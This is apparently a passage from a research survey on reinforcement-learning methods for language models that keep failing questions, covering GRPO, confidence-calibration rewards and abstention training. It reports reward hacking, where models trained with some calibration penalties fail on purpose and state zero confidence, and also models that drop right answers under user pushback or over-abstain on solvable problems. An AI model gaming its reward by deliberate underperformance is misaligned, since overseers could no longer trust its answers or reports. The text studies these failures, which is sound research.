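*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training on the groups that dynamic sampling removes. It used 190 MATH problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had got either all of 512 attempts right or all of them wrong. The advantages vanished, leaving a standard penalty for drifting away from the original model, so the training mostly held the model in place. This confirms the algebra, but it is weak evidence about failure in particular because the set mixes problems the model always solved with problems it never solved.

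In a more informative experiment, the same researchers trained separate copies of the model on one problem each. The original model had failed ten of these problems in all eight attempts. Three of the ten copies trained on them never got a right answer during training, and they finished with 62.8 to 64.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 64.0 for the original model. The other seven copies eventually got right answers. Four of them improved on MATH-500 and three got worse, with scores from 48.0 to 71.4 percent.

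So the all-wrong groups did almost no harm, and the danger came from the first lucky success, which GRPO amplifies. On one geometry problem, the rewarded rollout was just the answer, 40, with no reasoning. Training on that problem cut the model's average response from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps, and its MATH-500 score fell from 65.0 to 48.4 percent. A trainer who keeps sampling answers to a nearly hopeless question until one is right may reinforce a guess.

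Results were similar with larger training sets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.1 percent on five mathematics benchmarks before training and 46.7 percent after training on the full MATH set. Its average was 35.5 percent after training only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and 47.6 percent after training on problems it had solved at least once.

### Imitating an answer the model does not know

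The trainer usually has the correct answer and could make the model imitate it. The objection is that this may teach the model to invent facts.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) provide the classic evidence in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S model short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. They drew 170 answers to each question with varying prompts and called the fact unknown if none was right, so an unknown fact is a very large all-wrong group. About 36 percent of the facts were unknown.

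They then trained the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, and it learned the unknown ones slowly. When training stopped at the best score on held-back questions, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm. They did harm when training continued until the model could reproduce every example. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5 percent on new questions at the early stopping point and 25.8 percent at the end. Its score on the facts that the original model had known most reliably fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent. Performance also got worse on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

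Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the model was right 61.8 percent of the time when it did give an answer, however long training lasted. With early stopping, it answered 58.7 percent of questions, so it got about 36 percent of all questions right, compared with 43 percent under ordinary training.

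Later experiments confirm the damage but suggest that new facts cause most of it by interfering with stored facts about similar-looking things. Gekhman and colleagues had thought the model was learning to give answers that had no basis in its knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three Qwen and Llama models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell from 93 to 78 percent. New facts about invented places with realistic names caused a lot of forgetting, while new facts about random codes caused almost none, even when there were a million of them. The names shouldn't have made a difference if the model were simply learning to guess.

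Kaplan and colleagues also trained the model on the new facts while penalizing it for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. It learned the new facts almost as well as before, and the loss on old ones shrank from about 15 points to 2. This makes the objection to imitation much weaker than it was in 2024, since a careful trainer can apparently avoid most of the harm.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result for anyone who trains on persistent errors. The study used invented biographies with four attributes, such as university and year of birth. When every training example for one attribute was unknown to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The decline was much more gradual when the training set kept some known examples of the same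 type. A collection of persistent errors may well include whole types of question that the model fails, without any easier cases to protect its accuracy. However, adding a few known examples late in training repaired much of the damage.

All of these experiments used facts that a model can only memorize. A worked multiplication demonstrates a method, so it's unclear how far the results apply to it.

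### Wrong labels and unclear causes

Sometimes the model is right and the trainer is wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* includes a problem about how much a man spends in total on pills if he takes nine a day for 14 days. The recorded answer is 41 dollars, which is the cost for one day. The model calculated that figure, multiplied it by 14 and correctly answered 574. Any criticism based on the recorded answer would be invalid, and a model that kept answering 574 would appear to be rejecting a valid correction.

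Mislabeled questions are more common in all-wrong groups than in the dataset as a whole. Suppose 2 percent of a dataset's labels are wrong and the model never matches them. Suppose it also fails every rollout on 20 percent of the correctly labeled questions. Mislabeled questions then make up 0.02/(0.02 + 0.196), or about 9 percent, of the all-wrong groups, more than four times their share of the dataset. Faulty criticism also leaves questions unsolved, and it accounted for up to 31 percent of them on some of Jiang and colleagues' tasks.

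Even a correctly labeled failure doesn't show what went wrong. The model may lack a fact, misread the question or get one addition wrong, and it receives the same reward of 0 in each case. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, had a language model judge the individual steps in answers to 500 MATH problems without knowing whether the final answers were right. It judged 51.5 percent of the steps in the wrong answers to be correct.

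Having both right and wrong rollouts in a group partly protects correct steps from being punished. The update contrasts the two kinds of rollout, so its effects on a correct partial product that appears in both largely cancel out. A group with only wrong rollouts has no right ones to offset the penalty.

### Penalizing confident errors

The main objection to discarding these cases is that it wastes a great deal of work. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with sixteen rollouts per question, all sixteen were wrong in about 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's groups early in GRPO training and in about 35 percent at the end. Yu and colleagues, who also counted groups in which every rollout was right, found no signal in 59 percent of the steps of a run with eight rollouts per question.

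Feng and colleagues propose LENS (Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples), which uses the probability the model gave each rollout, the only thing that still differs within an all-wrong group. An ideal model would split all its probability evenly among the right answers, so each would have probability *D*, which is one divided by the number of right answers. If the actual model gives an answer probability *p*, then *p/D* can serve as its estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

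LENS fits these estimates to the observed results by maximum likelihood. A right answer contributes log(*p/D*), and a wrong one contributes log(1 − *p/D*). The derivative of the second expression with respect to *p* is −1/(*D* − *p*). Because a small change in *p* equals *p* times the change in log *p*, the wrong answer enters the update with the coefficient

−p/(D − p).

A right answer keeps its coefficient of 1, but a wrong answer now gets this penalty instead of 0. With *D* = 1, a wrong answer with a probability of 0.5 gets −0.5/0.5 = −1.0, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets −0.1/0.9 ≈ −0.11. Because more probable mistakes get larger penalties, the penalties don't cancel on average the way equal ones do, as in the example with A, B and C.

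The probability of a long answer is tiny, so in practice LENS uses the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. *D* is unknown for a question without a right rollout, so LENS sets it to twice the highest *p* in the group, which fixes the largest penalty at −1. It then divides the penalties by the number of rollouts, subtracts their mean and gives all-wrong groups a quarter of the normal weight.

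Because LENS subtracts the mean, it makes the less confident wrong answers more probable. Take sixteen wrong rollouts, eight with confidence 0.5 and eight with confidence 0.1. After all the adjustments, the more confident ones get an advantage of about −0.007 and the others about +0.007. This encourages the model to explore but doesn't indicate where the right answer is. The effect is also small compared with an ordinary GRPO group of sixteen with one success, where each failure gets −0.26.

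It helped nonetheless. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the penalty in different kinds of group and tested it on MATH:

| Where the LENS penalty applied | Right in one attempt | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (GRPO) | 56.9% | 82.8% |
| Mixed groups only | 57.4% | 83.2% |
| All-wrong groups only | 58.1% | 83.4% |
| Both | 58.6% | 83.4% |

With a different training set and two runs per method, single-attempt accuracy rose from 54.1 to 56.6 percent for Llama and from 67.1 to 68.6 percent for Qwen-2.5-3B. The gains were larger on levels 4 and 5, the hardest MATH problems, where all-wrong groups would be expected to matter most. The paper shows that comparison only as training curves.

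Only the row for all-wrong groups bears on whether to discard them, and its gain of 1.3 points comes from a single run. Feng and colleagues compared LENS with plain GRPO, which keeps all-wrong groups in the batch, where they contribute nothing to learning. Dynamic sampling would have replaced them with mixed groups. Choosing between reusing a failed group and replacing it would require a comparison with the same total amount of sampling.

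LENS is also vulnerable to wrong labels. In the pill problem, where the label is wrong and the correct answer is 574, a model that is sure of 574 gets the heaviest penalty in its group.

### Training on wrong answers alone

A second challenge comes from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with a penalty for wrong answers and no reward for right ones. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 63.2 to 75.7 percent, close to the 76.3 percent it reached with GRPO. Training only on right answers raised accuracy to 74.1 percent.

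Penalties also preserved the variety of the model's answers. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model and the model trained on penalties each solved 96.9 percent of the problems at least once, compared with 95.5 percent for the model trained with GRPO and 91.2 percent for the model trained only on right answers.

Zhu and colleagues explain that a penalty moves probability from the wrong answer to the alternatives, in proportion to how probable those already are. If C is the right answer in the example with A, B and C, only A and B get penalties, and C's score rises by 0.09 on average. In general, the right answer's score rises by an average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability. At *p* = 0.001 the rise is about 0.001, and nearly all the probability taken from one wrong answer goes to other wrong answers.

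The gain therefore depends on the model already assigning the right answer a reasonable probability, and Zhu and colleagues recommend their approach for models with strong prior knowledge. Their model could solve most of MATH before training began. The penalties also applied to wrong answers in groups that contained some right ones, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a good deal from its failures, but not that it does so from groups where every answer is wrong.

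Other work also finds that models learn more from some failures than from others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a result by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for failures on questions that a model usually gets right. GRPO penalizes a single failure among eight rollouts as strongly as it rewards a single success among eight. They paired one such question with a hard question that the model occasionally solved, and discarded candidates it nearly always or never solved. Training on this pair worked better than training on two questions chosen by a common rule. On AMC 2023, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 94 to 97 percent, a difference of about one problem. The gain on AIME 2025 was larger, but the hard training question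 came from AIME 2025 itself.

If a trainer has only a reward of 0 for every rollout in a group, discarding the group is sound. The average update would be zero anyway, and the trainer can use the same amount of sampling on questions with mixed results. The model's own probabilities give some reason to keep the group, though so far the measured benefit is small and there is no comparison with replacing the group. Text from a critic changes the problem more because it may identify the faulty step, while the calculations above assume that the trainer knows only that the answers are wrong.

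## The view that confidence should fall

A trainer who knows only that an answer is wrong can still judge the model's confidence in it. If the model gave 7,016,652 as the product and stated 90 percent confidence, the 90 percent was also an error, and the model can correct it without getting better at multiplication. On this view, the model may keep its answer, but its stated confidence should match the chance that the answer is right.

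To teach a model to be less confident in answers it gets wrong, the trainer only needs to know whether each answer is right, not how to solve the problem or why the model failed. The lower confidence also helps people who have no answer key, since a wrong answer given with 20 percent confidence at least comes with a warning. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't teach this, because it rewards a lucky guess as much as an answer the model can derive and penalizes a wrong guess no more than an admission of ignorance.

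### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, then a short analysis of its doubts and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = z − (q − z)²,

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

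If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to *q* is 2(p − q), so the best confidence to state is *p* itself. With *p* = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns only 0.40. When *q* equals *p*, the expected reward is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

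Unlike the ordinary reward, this one can differ between rollouts in a group where every answer is wrong. Four wrong answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 earn −0.81, −0.49, −0.25 and −0.09. Damani and colleagues subtract the mean, −0.41, but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.40, −0.08, +0.16 and +0.32. LENS also extracts a signal from such a group, but it uses the probability of the whole rollout, while RLCR uses the confidence that the model states, which a user can read.

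The signal disappears if all four rollouts state the same confidence, because their rewards are then equal. GRPO also applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, so the +0.32 makes the faulty working of the least confident rollout more probable too. These side effects cancel on average unless confidence is related to the working, in which case training favors the errors that the model already doubts.

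RLCR also gives a model little incentive to start solving questions it almost always gets wrong. Raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.05 to the expected reward in ordinary training, but only 0.0075 to *p*². RLCR therefore mainly teaches low confidence on the questions where persistent errors are most common.

### When a deliberate error pays

Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake. Without the reward for correctness, the best expected score is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This score is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so any model can get the highest score by giving a nonsensical answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the calibration reward, and it ended with perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

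Adding a reward for correctness prevents this only if the confidence penalty is suitably limited. Damani and colleagues show that, at any confidence *q*, the penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the reward for being right. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper scoring rules, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. With the Brier score, the excess is 1 − 2*q*, which is at most 1. With the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so the excess is ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches zero.

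Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, calculate when a model earns more reward on average by failing on purpose and reporting zero confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, this happens when its chance of being right is below about 65 percent. With a doubled Brier penalty, the threshold is 50 percent. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several paragraphs, after randomly removing two of the paragraphs supplied with each question. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

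| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The model lost the largest share of its right answers on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Late in training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The effect varies a lot between datasets. Doubling the penalty had almost no effect on one set of mathematics problems and cut accuracy to nearly zero on another. Damani and colleagues had seen no collapse when they tried the logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA with a larger model.

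A trainer might want a heavier penalty for overconfidence because persistent errors often come with high confidence. Tan and colleagues constructed rewards that punish overconfidence more than RLCR does without giving the model an incentive to make deliberate errors. The strictest of these penalizes a wrong answer at 0.9 confidence by 1.40 instead of 0.81. It produced well-calibrated models, but on one mathematics dataset accuracy on the easy problems was 33.1 percent, compared with 51.1 percent under RLCR, a loss the theory does not explain.

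### RLCR against ordinary reinforcement learning

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions from which they had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They trained separate models on mathematics problems.

Their two most relevant measures here are calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. Discrimination, described earlier, is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing.

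| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar tests | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar tests | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

After ordinary training on HotpotQA, the model stated a confidence of 90 to 100 percent almost every time. A model that always states 100 percent confidence but is right 63 percent of the time has a calibration error of 0.37. RLCR removed most of that error and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

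The reward contributed more than the written analysis of doubts. Asking the ordinarily trained model for such an analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09. A second model trained to grade the first model's answers did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, but did worse on the unfamiliar tests.

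An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large. RLCR also helped a newer model, Qwen3-8B, less. On HotpotQA, its calibration error was 0.36 after ordinary training and 0.23 after RLCR, and its discrimination rose only from 0.53 to 0.58. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question. The average confidences in mutually exclusive answers should add up to at most 1, but on unfamiliar tests they often added up to more. After a criticism, a model with this fault could replace one wrong answer given with 80 percent confidence with another given with the same confidence.

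These experiments involved no criticism. They dealt with confidence in a first answer, which should match the chance that such answers are right. The right level of confidence is harder to determine after an objection.

### How far confidence should fall

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. When a critic criticizes an answer, the model keeps it 40 percent of the time if it is wrong and 80 percent of the time if it is right. The chance that a kept answer is wrong depends on which answers the critic criticizes.

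| | Critic objects to every answer | Critic flags 90% of wrong and 10% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers criticized | 300 | 270 |
| Right answers criticized | 700 | 70 |
| Wrong answers kept | 120 | 108 |
| Right answers kept | 560 | 56 |
| Share of kept answers that are wrong | 17.6% | 65.9% |

Before any criticism, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. If the critic objects to everything, its objection carries no information, but the model keeping its answer is evidence that the answer is right, so confidence should rise from 70 to 82 percent. If the careful critic objects and the model keeps its answer, confidence should fall from 70 to 34 percent.

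Bayes' rule separates the two effects. The odds that a kept answer is right are

(0.7/0.3) × (0.10/0.90) × (0.80/0.40) = 0.52,

or 34 percent. The careful critic's objection divides the odds by nine, and the decision to keep the answer doubles them. With this model, confidence in a kept answer should fall only if the critic flags wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones.

Real users may not meet that standard. At the pushback rates in Huang's conversations, the model in the example should raise its confidence in a kept answer from 70 to 79 percent. At the rates from the second judging model, it should raise its confidence only to about 71 percent.

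Keeping an answer can also be a sign that it is wrong. When Tran objected to all of Qwen2.5-7B's answers without giving reasons, wrong answers stayed wrong about twice as often as right ones stayed right, though some of the wrong answers may have changed to other wrong ones. The objections carried no information, but the model abandoned so many right answers that its final answers deserved much less confidence than its first ones.

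A model cannot learn any of this from persistent errors alone. With the careful critic, the training set would contain the 108 wrong answers that the model kept and none of the 56 right ones. The best confidence on such a set is zero, so RLCR would teach the model to state zero whenever it keeps a criticized answer. Over all 164 kept answers, this would give a Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.22 from stating 34 percent each time. With the critic who objects to everything, stating zero would give a score of 0.82, worse than the 0.15 from stating the correct 82 percent. The trainer therefore has to include right answers that the model kept after criticism, in roughly the proportion that it will meet in use.

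### Lower confidence in everything

Lowering all of a model's confidences can greatly improve its calibration without helping anyone find the errors. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model can look well calibrated if it gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, like the model in the earlier example that gave 60 percent for all ten answers.

A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows what is missing:

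Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + a(1 − a).

Here *a* is overall accuracy. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each confidence group, and resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and *a*. The model that gives 60 percent every time scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The other calibrated model in that example, which gives 80 percent to five answers and 40 percent to the rest, scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20, with the whole difference due to resolution.

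*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this decomposition to three kinds of confidence. Their calibration errors, between 0.036 and 0.043, were statistically indistinguishable, but consensus among the model's answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The pooled figures for each kind cover different questions, so the comparison is rough.

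However, agreement among a model's answers would be a poor guide to persistent errors, because a model can repeat the same mistake. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and rewarded the word "sure" when at least five answers, including the one in question, had the same meaning. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times and says "sure" each time earns this reward ten times. An and Xu added a separate reward for correctness to discourage uniform wrong answers, but "sure" still earns more than "unsure" on each of those answers.

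*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) points out that calibration error may fall during training simply because accuracy rises. If a model's stated confidence stays at 90 percent while its accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent, the error falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

*RL-ARC* (2026) provides a useful check by shuffling a model's confidences randomly among its answers. Shuffling makes no difference to the model that always says 60 percent. For the model that says 80 and 40 percent, it raises the expected Brier score from 0.20 to 0.28 because the confidences are no longer attached to the answers they were meant for. The models trained in that study had lower calibration errors and Brier scores than their shuffled versions on both familiar and unfamiliar tests, so their improvement came partly from matching confidence to particular answers.

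### Getting low confidences into training

If a model starts out stating nearly the same confidence every time, RLCR can lower its confidence overall more easily than it can improve discrimination, meaning how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three models and found a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of responses. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, calibration error fell but discrimination did not rise.

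They prove that the update to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. Suppose a model always fails a question and states 0.9 in 95 percent of its rollouts and 0.3 in the other 5 percent. The average push towards 0.3 is 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.81 − 0.09), or 0.034. It would be 0.18, about five times as strong, if the model stated each value half the time. There is also a 66 percent chance that the model states 0.9 in all eight rollouts of a group, in which case it learns nothing from the group.

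Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of imitation before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result, 1 if right or 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 20 percent of the time, the target is 0.6 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones. The targets still average 0.2, so they separate right answers from wrong ones while keeping the overall confidence correct. The model imitates the target confidence for every answer, but it imitates the reasoning only for right answers. It can therefore learn low confidence from a persistent error without learning the faulty reasoning behind it.

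| Training of Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, mathematics | Discrimination, mathematics | Calibration error, other tasks | Discrimination, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

On tasks unlike the training data, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error but worsened discrimination, as would happen if the model had become less confident in general. RLCR alone improved discrimination on these tests, so its flat training curve understates its effect. Combining the two gave the best results on all four measures without reducing accuracy.

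### Confidence over several turns

A model's confidence may fall after criticism for reasons unrelated to the criticism. In Tran's tests, Qwen2.5-7B lowered its stated confidence by an average of 0.10 when the user said the answer was correct and asked for it again, and by the same amount when the user asked again without agreeing. Tran attributes the fall to the conversation continuing. That can't be the whole explanation, because confidence fell by just 0.01 when the user wrote only "Again, briefly".

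The model was also underconfident before the user objected. In a comparison on 195 questions, it was right 59 percent of the time but stated an average confidence of 28 percent. After the user objected and named a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 44 percent and stated confidence to 10 percent. Calibration error fell from 0.50 to 0.38, but average confidence was still about 30 points too low. Training this model to be less confident would move its average confidence even further below its accuracy.

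Conversation can also raise a model's confidence without good reason. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models identify a secret city from a series of hints, and sometimes replaced a hint with an exchange containing no information. For Llama-3.1-8B, P(True) rose by 11.8 points after the empty exchange and by 9.7 after a real hint. In a similar game restricted to yes-or-no questions, empty exchanges tended to lower P(True).

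They then asked the models whether the hints so far were enough to show that the answer was the only correct one. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of "yes" fell from 14 to 3 percent after an empty exchange and rose to 28 percent after a real hint. With Qwen2.5-72B, it fell by 12 or 13 points in both cases, so the method isn't dependable across models. Their calibration measure for whole conversations is also limited, because it compares average confidence with average accuracy at each stage. A method could score perfectly by giving every answer at a stage the same confidence.

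In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user tries to talk the model out of its answer. They calculated calibration error separately for each turn, with confidence based on the probability of the answer's tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the error rose from 0.06 on the first answer to 0.26 after one persuasive message. Of the conversations in which confidence rose, an average of 23.7 percent across three datasets went from a right answer to a wrong one.

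Their remedy, MTCal, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations. The training target for each answer is the accuracy of other answers from the same turn that the model had given similar probabilities. This cut the error after the persuasive message from 0.26 to 0.02, and a network trained on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on two other datasets. The Brier scores improved less. Llama's score over all turns on TriviaQA went from 0.22 to 0.20. Stating 50 percent every time would give 0.25. The network needs access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it with closed models.

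MTCal also learns from conversations in which the user sent randomly chosen persuasive messages after right and wrong answers alike, much like the critic in the Bayes example who objects to everything. A network trained on such conversations learns how likely a kept answer is to be right when the objection carries no information. If it then assessed answers flagged by a careful critic, it could assign them far too much confidence, as the gap between 82 and 34 percent in the Bayes example suggests.

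## The view that the model should learn to abstain

The third view is that a model that stays wrong after criticism should learn to say "I don't know" to questions of that kind. A stated confidence of 34 percent warns the user, but the user still sees the wrong answer. The case for abstaining is strongest when neither criticism nor another attempt would produce the right answer. The model can then only give a wrong answer or none, and in medicine or law a plausible wrong answer can do far more damage than no answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages guessing because it scores an abstention as an error.

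### How sure a model needs to be

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if *p* exceeds 1/2. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the average is p − (1 − p)L, and answering pays only if

p > L/(1 + L).

The threshold is 0.8 for a penalty of 4 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. Equivalently, the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), have to exceed the penalty *L*. C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input.

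In the Bayes example, an answer that the model kept after criticism was right with probability 0.34 if the critic was careful and 0.82 if the critic objected to everything. If a right answer scores 1 point and an error loses 1, the model should withhold the first answer, which would score −0.32 on average, and give the second, which would score +0.64. More generally, the model should give an answer only if the penalty for an error is smaller than the odds that the answer is right, which are 0.52 for the first answer and 4.7 for the second.

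The same arithmetic applies to the small model that abstained on 94 percent of its persistent errors and 62 percent of its right answers when given the option. It withheld about 76 wrong answers and 71 right ones, which is a net benefit if *L* is above 0.93. A trainer can estimate *p* from the model's record, but *L* depends on what each user wants the answer for, and a developer who trains a model to abstain sets one penalty for all of them.

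### Labeling the questions a model got wrong

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to abstain by having it imitate examples. The model answers each training question once, and the trainer compares its answer with the correct one. Each training example consists of the question, the correct answer, a prompt asking whether the model is sure, and the words "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. The main version trains the model to imitate correct answers it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful when it went on too long.

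These labels imply a threshold of 1/2. If the model gets a share *p* of similar questions right, a share *p* of those examples end in "sure". A model that learns these shares and picks the more likely word will say "unsure" whenever *p* is below 1/2, as it should with a penalty of 1.

The researchers tested R-Tuning by ranking answers by confidence and measuring how well the right ones ranked above the wrong ones. It beat ordinary imitation in 10 of 12 comparisons on two datasets. The large gains, of 10 to 17 points, all came from LLaMA-13B, the biggest of the three models, and most of the other gains were under a point.

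Another version needs no answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the half with the most varied answers is labeled "unsure". This version generally did even better, but it's a poor fit for persistent errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times would learn to say that it is sure.

### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the labels with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and trained with GRPO. If one of eight rollouts abstains and the other seven are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as one right answer among seven wrong ones gets under the ordinary reward. The model would otherwise learn nothing from such a group, because it contains no right answer, but with this reward it learns to abstain.

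In groups that also contain right answers, the abstention gains if more than half of the answers are wrong and loses if fewer than half are. This is the same threshold of 1/2, applied to the model's current attempts.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The last column is calculated from the others.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Selective risk |
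|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Imitation of correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 49% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

TruthRL's rate of right answers was 3.7 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, and its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower. This is a net improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.18 times the credit for a right one. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5 percent of the time, while some of the other trained models were wrong on nearly every question. That subset is the closest thing in the study to a collection of persistent errors, but it has so few answerable questions that a model that abstained on everything would have scored even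 better.

### Labels go out of date

R-Tuning's labels reflect which questions the model could answer before training, and training changes that. On CRAG, training with the right-or-wrong reward raised the share of right answers by 11.5 points, so the model became able to answer many questions it had previously failed. Labeling such questions "I don't know" teaches the model to abstain where it could have learned the answer.

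Wei and colleagues tried to improve their own reward by sampling 256 answers to each question before training and, where none was right, giving abstentions +1 instead of 0. Averaged over four datasets, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They blame the labels, which stayed fixed as the model learned. The labels also set a low bar for counting a question as known. A model that gets a question right once in a hundred attempts has a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 256, so the question usually counts as known.

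TruthRL compared its method with a version of R-Tuning that used the same 256 answers and taught the model to say "I don't know" when all of them were wrong. Before training, Llama solved 83 percent of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. After this R-Tuning on CRAG, it abstained on 91.3 percent of them and got 2.4 percent right. After training with TruthRL's method, it abstained on 2.7 percent and got 84.6 percent right.

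A label based on a persistent error would become outdated in the same way, and replacing it takes more work because the trainer has to run the rounds of criticism again. With the three-way reward, the trainer avoids this problem by grading fresh rollouts at every step.

### Abstentions the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention only if the model sometimes abstains. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) allowed IBM's Granite-3.3-2B to answer "I don't know" on competition mathematics, and it did so on 0.03 percent of problems. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight rollouts contains an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model never abstained.

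Before reinforcement learning, the researchers then trained the model by imitation to answer "I don't know" to every problem it had got wrong. This made abstention hard to limit. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, the model abstained on 96.1 percent of the problems and solved 1.9 percent, though the original model had solved about half.

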